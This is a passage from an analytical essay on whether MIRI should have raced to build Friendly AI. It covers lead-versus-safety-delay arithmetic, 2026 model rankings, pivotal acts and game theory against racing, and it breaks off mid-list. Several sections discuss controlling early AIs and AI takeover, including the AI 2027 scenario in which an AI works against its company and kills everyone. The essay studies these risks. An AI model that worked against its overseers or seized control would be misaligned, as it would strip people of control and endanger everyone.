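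The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, asked how much research is enough. He argued that even an AI Yudkowsky wrote that day would be more likely to be Friendly than one written by a competitor who had never considered the matter. Yudkowsky should therefore, in Alexander's view, study Friendliness until the last moment at which he could still win, and then build as fast as possible. Since Yudkowsky seemed to intend to continue his research until he was fully satisfied, Alexander inferred that Yudkowsky must have a very low opinion of his competitors.

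Carl Shulman, who later worked at the Institute, gave the most careful answer. He said that it is not wrong in principle to cut precautions because a rival is even more reckless, but people go wrong when they use the argument in a biased way. A small calculation supports him on both counts. As before, let p and r be the chances that a team's AI and its rival's AI are safe, and let q be the team's chance of finishing first. Then the chance of a good outcome is

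qp + (1 − q)r.

Suppose a careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of building a safe AI if it does, while its rival's AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of a good outcome is 24%. If the team drops some precautions, so that it has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 50% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome rises to 30%, and dropping them was right. But if the hurried AI is really less than 38% likely to be safe, or the rival's is more than 30% likely, the team has made things worse. A team with the bias that Wei Dai described will overestimate the safety of its own AI and underestimate the safety of its rival's, and both mistakes will lead it to drop too many precautions.

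A later commenter on the thread suggested that Yudkowsky could perhaps avoid the race by combining his theory with somebody else's AGI, if they finished at about the same time. Yudkowsky said at the 2013 meeting that he had never had much hope of approaching a project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

### "Medium probability"

Yudkowsky had said more than once that MIRI had a medium probability of success. In 2013, a LessWrong reader asked where he got that estimate, which started the debate *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* The word "medium" mattered because Yudkowsky did not accept arguments that multiply a tiny chance of success by an enormous payoff, so he could not ask for donations by arguing that even a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world is worth a lot.

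His first answer was that almost nobody else was working on the problem, so one more person would add more than on a problem that already had many people working on it. He also said that people were assuming the problem must be very hard because it was important, but that important problems aren't necessarily hard.

A commenter called Furcas agreed that workshops and salaries would produce progress but doubted that this would lead to success. Furcas argued that MIRI had only one chance to get the answer right and was racing researchers with an easier problem, who only needed to build an AI that could improve itself, whether or not it was Friendly. If they finished first, it would not matter that MIRI was 80% of the way there. Another participant added that practice often gets ahead of theory, since the world's economy came to depend on encryption before anyone had proved the schemes secure.

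Furcas believed that disaster was likely, and that if humanity escaped it, there was a more than 10% chance, perhaps 50%, that MIRI's work had been valuable. Shulman thought both figures were too high.

He thought disaster less likely because early AIs might help with safety. He argued that developers can restrain an AI that is not vastly superhuman much as societies restrain people, and that they can also inspect its internal states, adjust its desires and test copies of it. If 10 to 50 people could solve safety and build an AGI in under 50 years, as MIRI assumed, then he thought 100 to 500 AIs that were not much smarter than people, but ran 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. That is longer than his assumptions require, since 50 years of work at that speed takes about 15 days even without the extra workers.

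Wei Dai objected that AIs of that kind might be better at technical work than at the philosophy he thought Friendliness required, in which case they would speed up dangerous research more than safety research. He also objected that people could check very little of the work if the AIs did 50 years of it in a month. Shulman replied that people could break the work into small questions, such as finding a proof that a computer can verify, and have the AIs check one another. He agreed that the plan depended on how much faster the safety work went and on how well rival countries got along. The plan also requires somebody to hold back the more powerful AIs, though only for that month.

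Shulman also thought MIRI was unlikely to make the difference between survival and extinction. He judged that its existence had lowered the risk by less than ten percentage points. He didn't mean this as a criticism, since most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one and are still worth funding. Governments had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, although the chance of a collision like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about 1 in 100 million a year. At that rate, a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars. MIRI could deserve support with a far smaller chance, so neither it nor Furcas needed to insist on a medium one.

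Yudkowsky would not put a number on the chance of success. He said that people sometimes do the impossible, and he did not know how to estimate the probability of that. He thought the same doubters would have told him he could not write the world's most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and use it to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists, which he had done. People learn what is possible, he said, by attacking the hardest part of a problem directly. He also argued that donors did not need an absolute probability, since they could compare the plausibility of different plans.

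Shulman answered that overconfidence is as common among entrepreneurs who fail as among those who succeed. Yudkowsky's list of surprising successes left out the failures, which included a programming language, a commercial software venture and the early plan to build an AI before nanotechnological wars in 2015. Shulman said he would not have believed such claims even from John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, if von Neumann could not persuade his peers to accept roughly the same estimate.

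Shulman had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to try something whose odds nobody can calculate, but they don't justify calling the odds medium. Yudkowsky's point about comparing plans is sounder, and it makes the whole case for building Friendly AI first depend on the claim that no other strategy would do better.

### Whether anything else would do better

In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, says he had always understood MIRI's pitch to be that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, critics who list the plan's faults, as Wei Dai does, must also name a better plan to refute the pitch.

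Forming a Friendly AI team is one of several proposed responses to the danger of AGI. *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists it with raising awareness of the danger, finding ways to confine an AGI, and differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Wei Dai preferred to raise human intelligence first, by cloning or embryo selection, and to delay AI until the resulting geniuses had grown up. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses have done more for unFriendly AI than for Friendly AI. More of them might lead to the same outcome sooner.

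Yudkowsky considered enhancing people at the start of his career and decided that it would take too long. He compared it to making a bird the size of a 747, and said that building the aeroplane would be easier. He was not very confident about this, and wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found a technique that was easier and safer than AI. But he thought that declining to work on Friendly AI would help only in a narrow range of cases, because waiting for enhancement is fatal if it takes longer than AI.

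Timing is another reason to choose differently. One participant in the 2013 debate asked whether people in 1960 should prefer to have ten smart people try to build a Friendly AI for the next twenty years, or to have a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both, but the example suggests that when AI is far away, it may be better to build up money and allies than to start on the problem directly.

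The most direct alternative is to persuade whoever leads the race to wait. Shulman (2011) looked for historical evidence on whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, and found little. Before the first atomic test, physicists informally calculated the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it was extremely improbable. They did a more formal analysis only after the tests. Nobody in charge had to choose between the bomb and a serious chance of destroying the world, so the case is poor evidence of whether leaders would stop or press on.

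### How MIRI's plan changed

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute described its purpose on tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. The Institute believed that somebody had to do this and took on the job itself.

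Early in 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the director, reached a compromise on new bylaws. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. In June Muehlhauser wrote that he hoped building one would not be necessary. At the October meeting Yudkowsky still summed up the mission as "just go do it", but he added that the work could happen outside MIRI, at any project that took safety far more seriously than the AI projects he saw around him.

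People who were there still disagree about how firm the original plan was. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, writes in a comment on Wei Dai's essay that over roughly a decade around MIRI's researchers, he understood their strategy as technical research, building up a field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. His description fits the period after 2013, but the tax forms and the video are better evidence for the earlier years, and they support Wei Dai's account.

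MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, according to Longterm Wiki. It came to describe its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact", which it could do without building anything. In 2017 its leaders hoped that some careful project would build a limited aligned AI, just powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger. In 2018 they began keeping most new research secret by default. In 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, announced that the research he had been most excited about had largely failed.

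MIRI changed direction again in 2023 and explained the new strategy in January 2024. Its first objective became an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood much better how to make it safe. MIRI would still fund some alignment research, but it expected to prioritize policy and public communication. It doubted that the research would be finished in time unless governments delayed the technology.

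MIRI's leaders still expected that somebody would build a superintelligence if nobody intervened, and that it would be lethal. But they no longer believed that a small group could solve the problem in time, and the local strategy can't work unless one can. The remaining option was the kind of global political change that Yudkowsky had once thought much harder than raising a hundred million dollars.

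## How large a lead a careful developer needs

A developer's lead is how much sooner it would reach a given capability than its nearest rival if neither spent extra time on safety. Its safety delay, which other writers call the safety tax or alignment tax, is the extra time it needs to make its AI safe. A careful developer arrives first only if its lead is longer than its safety delay. A laboratory with a nine-month lead finishes three months before its rival if safety takes six months, but three months after it if safety takes a year. In 2008, Legg objected, in effect, that Yudkowsky's group had no lead and a very long delay.

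Safety work counts towards the delay only if it postpones the finish. Six weeks of tests on the completed system add six weeks, but two years of safety research done alongside other development add nothing. The condition also assumes that the rival spends no time on safety. If safety work delays the rival by two months, the careful developer has two more months to use.

### When nobody knows the lead

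Developers have to guess how far ahead they are. Suppose a project's estimate of its lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of six months. There is then a 16% chance that it is behind. If it needs a 12-month safety delay, it has a 16% chance of finishing first. With a 3-month delay, the chance is 69%. To be 90% sure of finishing first with the same standard deviation, it would need an average lead of almost 20 months for the 12-month delay and almost 11 months for the 3-month delay.

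The formula for the chance of a good outcome is the same as before, qp + (1 − q)r.

| Plan | Finishes first (q) | Own AI is safe (p) | Rival's AI is safe (r) | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 12 months | 16% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Cut the delay to 3 months | 69% | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| Take 12 months and share safety methods | 16% | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| Cut the delay and share safety methods | 69% | 50% | 40% | 47% |

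Shulman argued in 2008 that facing a more reckless rival can justify cutting precautions. This holds in the first two rows, where hurrying is worthwhile as long as the hurried AI is more than 34% likely to be safe. But the rival can make the same calculation, and if it cuts its own safety work in response, some or all of the gain disappears.

Sharing safety methods does more good than hurrying. A project that takes the full 12 months loses the race 84% of the time, so the outcome usually depends on the rival's AI. Even if the shared methods also helped the rival close half of the six-month gap, the chance of a good outcome would be 43%. Sharing also removes most of the reason to hurry. When the rival's AI is 40% likely to be safe, cutting the delay raises the chance of a good outcome by less than one percentage point, and above 41% it lowers that chance.

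These numbers depend on the assumptions that the first AI determines the outcome, that somebody can tell an AI that is 80% likely to be safe from one that is 50% likely, and that there is only one rival. A second rival, equally close and independent of the first, would lower the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 69% to 48% with the short delay, and from 16% to under 3% with the long one.

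The chance of finishing first depends on the uncertainty as well as the average. If the standard deviation were 12 months instead of six, the slow plan would finish first 31% of the time instead of 16%, and the fast plan 60% instead of 69%. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that more variance helps whoever is behind and hurts whoever is ahead. A developer is behind if its delay is longer than its lead, even if it has the best AI today.

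### Whether one team can pull far ahead

A lead of several years would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was mainly about whether any team could get such a lead, and MIRI published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson started with ordinary products such as lawnmowers and mobile phones, and asked what makes the best firm much better than the second best. The gap is wider when firms have very different resources, when one win helps a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when firms buy parts from one another, follow common standards and can learn what competitors are doing. Hanson thought information leaks were the main reason farming and industry spread to many peoples, whereas the first form of life on Earth seems to have left no trace of any other.

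Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team seemed to have an ideal head start in tools for improving tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

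Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to improve. He thought this speed explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. To show how short a decisive lead could be, he imagined a world that already had advanced nanotechnology, in which one state began running simulated researchers on computer chips a day before its rivals. Within an hour the researchers might upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed, and within another hour to a million times.

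He also argued that the gains would stay with the developer that made them. AI programs with different designs could not exchange what they had learned, and an AI could change its own code far more easily than sell the change to an AI built differently. Even if developers shared everything up to some date, the next discovery might enable one of them to take over the world.

Hanson thought the dispute came down to how much an AI's architecture (its basic design) matters compared with its content (the many small things it knows). If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it about a million times, and he did not think even that would be enough to take over the world. He saw no sign of such a series in AI research,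 only variations on a few old ideas. He also warned that people who call a technology winner-take-all can make it so, because a group that believes it is in a total war will refuse to share.

Hanson has so far been mostly right that competitors would stay close together. Developers now transfer what one AI has learned to another by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers or using the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic has traced such efforts to Chinese laboratories. More than one developer also has AI that helps with AI research. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

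Yudkowsky was right to expect single systems with general abilities instead of a market of narrow specialists. But he also said that smooth progress to average human ability, driven by researchers rather than the AI itself, would count against him to some degree. His strongest prediction was about what happens after an AI can do AI theory as well as its makers, so the record of earlier models cannot refute it.

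Shulman and Armstrong took a position between these two in 2011. They thought a project would not need to be years ahead, because a lead of a few months in an intelligence explosion could amount to many generations of technology. They thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let a country safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

To see how long such gaps last, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first nuclear tests by the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The shortest gap was three years, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Gaps this long would leave time for almost any safety delay. But the comparison probably overstates the lead an AI developer would have, because a bomb requires rare materials and large, specialised plants, while AI research, as they acknowledge,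 needs only skilled people and computers.

A fast takeoff also helps a careful developer less than it seems to. It turns each month of lead into a larger lead in capability, but it doesn't add any months, and a leader that pauses for safety just before the takeoff gets none of this benefit while it waits. One reader of Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* adds that a laboratory a million times ahead in capability may still be only a few months ahead in time. If a later starter improves itself at a faster rate, it will eventually overtake the leader unless the leader stops it.

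### What lengthens the lead and shortens the delay

Theft is the quickest way to lose a lead. A rival that copies a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets its capabilities immediately without doing the safety work. Secrecy protects against this, but it also keeps out outsiders who might find a flaw in the design. Strong security for the weights doesn't have that drawback, and some safety rules call for it. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to report how they keep unreleased weights from being copied or changed.

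Computing power is easier to measure. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put the American advantage over China at about ten times as much computing power in late 2025, and reckoned this to be worth one to two years. If the time grows with the logarithm of the ratio, as is usual in such estimates, then

lead = T × log₁₀(R),

where R is the ratio of computing power and T is one to two years. He cites a projection that selling China advanced American chips would bring the ratio down to about two, which by this formula leaves a lead of four to seven months. Export controls therefore matter a great deal to anyone who wants the United States to have time for safety.

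More computing power for everybody hurts a careful leader. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, explains that plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance, and Bostrom expected them to be less concerned with safety.

Mergers can create a lead without any technical progress. If the two leading projects merge, their nearest rival is whoever was third. Hanson suggested milder versions, such as rival firms owning large shares in one another, so that each would mind less if another won. But a single national project concentrates power and might frighten a foreign rival into hurrying. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively concludes that it would be bad because of this concentration of power.

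Researchers can shorten the safety delay by doing more of the work before the system is finished. They can develop general methods early, such as ways to read a model's internal states, but they cannot study problems that only the finished system can reveal. If Bostrom is right that the most productive months of safety research come after the system is ready, part of the delay cannot be avoided this way.

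Safety methods that need little extra computing power also shorten the delay. If a technique adds 10% to the computing power a model needs, and T is one to two years, the formula gives a delay of two weeks to a month. A technique that doubles the computing power causes a delay of four to seven months. Most developers would accept the shorter delay even in a close race, which makes research into such low-compute methods useful to people who have no hope of building the first powerful AI themselves.

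### How close the leaders are at the end of 2026

No company has a measured lead long enough to cover even a three-month delay. On 27 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of model capability, one point above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's best model in that ranking, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. Anthropic's lead lasted less than two weeks. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was in first place with 60 in the first week of November.

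The research group Epoch AI keeps a different index, which jointly estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of each model and puts both on one scale. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* on 26 November that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on this index at about 174.

Points on Epoch AI's scale can be roughly converted to time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months, according to Epoch AI, which works out to two points a month. When Lee compared the leaders in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's model was two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, or about a month. In software engineering, the skill closest to AI research, Anthropic's model was three points ahead, or about six weeks. At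 the slower rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024, the same gaps would be seven and eleven weeks.

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released, so a laboratory deciding whether it can wait does not know how good its rivals' best models are. Parekh describes figures from OpenAI for how badly its models predict text, where a lower number is better. GPT-6 Astra is at about 0.78, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and an unreleased model at 0.73. The gain from the best public model to the unreleased one is about 0.03, compared with about 0.02 between the two public models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautions that each laboratory uses its own data for this measure, so it cannot show which laboratory is ahead.

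Suppose two companies are expected to finish at the same time, and the gap between their actual finishing dates has a standard deviation of two months. A company that takes one extra month for safety then has a 31% chance of finishing first, and one that takes three extra months has a 7% chance. A company that takes an extra year would almost certainly finish second.

The gap between countries is larger, though estimates vary. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the gap has "effectively closed" (reported in Business Today, 2026) and that the top American model led by 2.7% in March.

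Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from the choice of tests. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the best American models on Artificial Analysis's index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in October, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. A follower can look closer than it is when the tests are easy or when it has trained for the well-known ones.

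A careful leader needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The usual figures measure something slightly different, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scaling01 forecasts about 11 months if Chinese developers as a group stay on trend, and a little under nine for the fastest of them. These forecasts would be useless if a model were stolen.

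If the United States' lead averages seven months, as Epoch found, and has a standard deviation of three months, the country would have a 91% chance of being first after a three-month safety delay and a 5% chance after a twelve-month delay.

### Whether a national lead can buy safety

The United States as a whole therefore has a lead that none of its companies has. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could give up some of its lead, if necessary, to get safety right during an intelligence explosion. A country one or two years ahead can stop and fix a problem, but a country only a month or two ahead probably cannot. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* quotes a comment that gives the same reason for wanting a large lead and adds that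 it lets a country stop without international cooperation.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but someone has to be able to use the lead. If Anthropic stopped for six months in late 2026, OpenAI and Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The American companies can use their lead over China to make time for safety only if they all stop together or the government makes them. Trying to widen the lead may also persuade China to race harder, which would cancel out part of the extra time.

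The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a developer facing this decision. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is about two months ahead of a Chinese competitor that has stolen one of its models. OpenBrain then finds evidence that its newest AI is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company shuts the AI down, returns to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read, while the government transfers its American rivals' computing power to it.

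The second ending works because the scenario assumes that a few months of intense effort would be enough to align the AI, and its writers call their technical assumptions there optimistic. If safety work had delayed the developer by a year, the same decision would have lost the race. The scenario usefully describes the pressure on the people deciding, but it is not evidence that a two-month lead is enough.

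Alexander has also estimated what safety rules would cost the United States. The California and New York bills he considered in 2025 mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He guessed that the tests would cost a company $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would take to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the real figure to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

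A 2% increase in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. By the formula above, that would shorten a lead of one to two years by three to six days. If he were wrong by a factor of five and the rules cost 10%, they would shorten it by two weeks to a month. He concludes that the effect is too small to decide the race, and that better security and chip tracking might even leave the United States further ahead.

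Strange Loop Canon replies that counting direct costs understates how much safety rules would slow experimentation at a laboratory. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the company down by much more than that. Safety rules also tend to grow once an agency exists to enforce them. The essay suggests that talented young researchers might avoid places with more compliance work. A reader disputes this last point, having watched many strong researchers leave other laboratories for Anthropic, including some who had never followed the AI safety debate.

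The critic is probably right about friction, and its size matters. A rule that slowed every American laboratory by 10% would set the country back about five weeks a year. That would noticeably shorten a seven-month lead, but it would not change the order among American companies, since all would be under the same rule. Strange Loop Canon does not measure the friction, and concludes that the answer depends on the rule, how fast AI improves itself and how soon China can catch up.

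Some proposals would cost far more than 2%. An Astral Codex Ten reader points out that safety advocates often want to limit new training runs to the computing power of the last generation, a restriction that becomes more expensive with every new data centre. The bills whose cost Alexander estimated would require a company to look for dangerous abilities and report them, but not to wait until its AI is safe. A company that needed a year to fix a serious problem would use up the whole seven-month lead and another five months.

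## What the winner would have to do next

Suppose a careful developer has a seven-month lead, spends six months on safety and finishes first with a Friendly AI. Its nearest rival still has chips, researchers and half-trained models, and will finish about a month later. Others will follow within a year or two. Any of their AIs could be unFriendly. If one hostile AI could wipe out humanity even in a world that already had a Friendly one, the winner has to stop every rival project and keep stopping new ones for as long as people know how to build computers.

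### Three plans for stopping the next AI

The most ambitious plan is to build a sovereign AI, which acts on humanity's behalf without taking orders from anyone. Yudkowsky proposed that it should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Its makers would not need a separate plan for dealing with rivals, because the AI would work one out. They would also give up control of the AI. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, gives this as a reason to want a sovereign eventually, since people who command a powerful AI may be tempted to make themselves "God-Emperors". Appointing overseers would not solve this, because they would face the same temptation. But he thought a sovereign raised such difficult safety problems that it should not be the first powerful AI anyone builds.

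A task AI does limited jobs that its operators give it. The idea was to use one for a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes this as a good event that would "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". The entry opens with a stricter test, requiring the act to make a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* reminds people who use the term loosely of this requirement.

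Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that people at MIRI discussed melting all the GPUs and copying human minds into computers. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the AI would have to do something much bigger. Another commenter remembers that, once the task AI had made the world stable, the plan was for a team of researchers, probably copied into computers, to solve the full problem of Friendliness. The task AI would postpone the hardest philosophical questions, but humanity would still have to answer them.

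The third plan is to use the lead to negotiate an agreement. The winner shows other governments and companies what it has built and offers them something, such as safety methods or a share of the benefits, if everyone stops building more dangerous systems. This overlaps with the second plan. Habryka describes the international ban that MIRI now seeks as a pivotal act, and it would be one under Arbital's definition if it lasted long enough.

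| Plan | What the AI must be like | What the developer must do | What everyone else must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI | Permanently right about what is good for people, even if nobody can correct it | Solve Friendliness completely, then give up control | Live under a power they did not choose |
| Task AI and pivotal act | Strong enough for the act, and obedient within narrow limits | Choose an act that works, and resist using the AI for anything else | Fail to prevent the act or to undo it |
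| Agreement | Safe enough to use, or alarming enough to persuade people | Stop, and let outsiders check that it has stopped | Consent, accept inspections and punish cheating |

Each plan also depends on who runs the winning project, because a developer with a sound method could still fail if its owner refused to use it. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky's list of what such a project would need, includes "trustworthy command". Even a token level of it requires keeping power away from people who oppose the very idea of aligning AI. His example is Google co-founder Larry Page, who, by Yudkowsky's account, expects AI to become friendly automatically and so might object to efforts to align it.

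### Destroying the chips

The usual example of a pivotal act is destroying every advanced AI chip in the world, which would not stop manufacturers from making more. Wei Dai says Yudkowsky always had a different act in mind, which Yudkowsky has kept secret. Wei Dai thinks that act has similar problems.

A task AI could destroy the chip factories as well. Rebuilding them would take years, but the engineers would still know how. If the industry recovered in three years and researchers needed thirty to solve the rest of the alignment problem, the AI would have to destroy the factories about ten times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten would succeed is only about 60%. The operators could instead leave the AI on watch to stop anyone from rebuilding, but then it would no longer be doing one limited task. They would be policing the world's industry for decades, with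 the temptations that Yudkowsky described.

Destroying the chips is a pivotal act that mostly gains time, and it makes a difference a billion years later only if somebody uses that time to put something lasting in place. A sovereign with the right values would last because it would never stop watching, and it might not need to destroy any chips. An agreement would work if governments inspected the factories, and governments able to do that could shut down the chips themselves. Anyone who proposes destroying the chips still has to say which of these two plans the delay is for.

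### Whether the winner would have the power

All this assumes that the first developer could impose its will on the others, or at least negotiate from a much stronger position. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would give the winner such an advantage.

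Their main reason is that power may depend on the gap between competitors, so no particular level of AI may be enough to dominate everyone below it. If levels of AI were numbered, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance. Military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which must be manufactured.

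A rival that is falling behind can steal the leading model. Stopping a determined state from doing this requires the fifth of five security levels in a widely used scheme, and AI companies have reached only the second or third. The rival can also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them, and it has a strong reason to do so if it thinks the leader is about to dominate it permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these points conclusive, because companies may use AI to improve their defences, and nobody knows how far a frightened government would go.

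An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of weeks into an enormous gap. One counterargument is that a country has an advantage only if its people still control the AI. Very rapid progress makes it more likely that nobody does, in which case no country has won. This is a good argument against a government's plan to race, but a weaker one against the original Friendly AI plan, in which the makers of a sovereign meant to give up control anyway.

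Aligning the AI would also deal with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The winner could misuse an obedient AI, or a rival could start a war to stop the winner from using it. AI that helps locate nuclear submarines would make such a war more likely, because every nuclear power would fear losing its ability to retaliate. Rapid change could break one institution after another until society collapsed. People could also gradually hand over control to obedient AIs, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

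*Against racing to AGI* puts the argument into a game between two countries. The numbers show what a country gets, with higher numbers better.

| Assumption | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than that case allows | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also less likely to give dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

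In the first two rows, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the third, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is not strictly dominant, since a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it also loses nothing in that case and still gains if the rival races. So a country that cannot influence its rival should race if there is any chance that the rival will.

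Their case depends on the claim that a country can influence its rival. Let a be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and b the chance that it races if the country holds back. Using the third row, racing is worth 3 − 2a on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so holding back is better when b is less than two-thirds of a. If racing makes the rival certain to race, holding back is better as long as it brings that chance below 67%. If the rival has only a 60% chance of racing in response, holding back has to bring it below 40%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only a ranking, so these thresholds are illustrative, but they show how much the argument depends on one country's restraint making the other more likely to hold back. It depends on this much less if extinction is far worse than a rival's dominance, a possibility they mention and set aside.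 The outcome when both race could then be worth less than 0, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were sure to race.

Governments might instead make sure that nobody wins. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues have proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but not last forever. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a dangerous project no longer needed a large data centre that an enemy could find. Deterrence also works only on governments that believe in the threat, and a government could mistakenly bomb a data centre used for something else.

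### How rivals would respond to the plan

The third argument against a pivotal act is that other people can hear about it. In *Pivotal act intentions*, the researcher Andrew Critch criticises the view that the best way to reduce existential risk is to help one aligned team forcibly shut down every other AGI project, even without violence. He finds the arguments for this view flawed and thinks it harms the institutions that adopt it.

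A forum post, *Claim*, suggests one way this could happen. It models two equally capable developers deciding whether to hurry, knowing that hurrying may cause a catastrophe. The first to build a Friendly AI immediately controls all further AI development. Suppose that each developer values a catastrophe at −1, the present situation at 0, its own Friendly AI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0, and that the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If its rival hurries, a developer that stays out has an expected value of −0.4. If it joins the race, the risk stays at 40% because still only one AI gets built, but there is now an even chance that a Friendly AI would be its own. The developer should therefore join, because doing so raises its expected value to −0.25.

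Now suppose that winning gives no control, so that both AIs eventually arrive and each brings its own 40% risk. Joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe to 64% and lowers the developer's expected value to −0.55, so it should stay out. With these values, a believable plan for a pivotal act turns a race that nobody wants to join into one that each developer must join if the other does. This effect depends on the risk being high. If it were below 20%, the developer would join whether or not winning gave control.

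A developer could keep its plan secret to avoid frightening rivals, but they might fear such a plan anyway, and secrecy would make it harder to reassure them. An agreement, by contrast, cannot work unless the other side knows about it.

### The case against the plan even if alignment is easy

People who defend MIRI's old plan usually say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* is Wei Dai's attempt to show that the plan was bad even on what people knew at the time. He gives five arguments:

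1. MIRI was relying on its own disputed philosophy, especially its own metaethics, the theory of what moral claims mean and what makes them true.
2. A small team could not find every hidden safety problem in time, or become confident enough to justify launching.
3. If the plan had otherwise worked, a small group would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI to do this if they had known about it, so it would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
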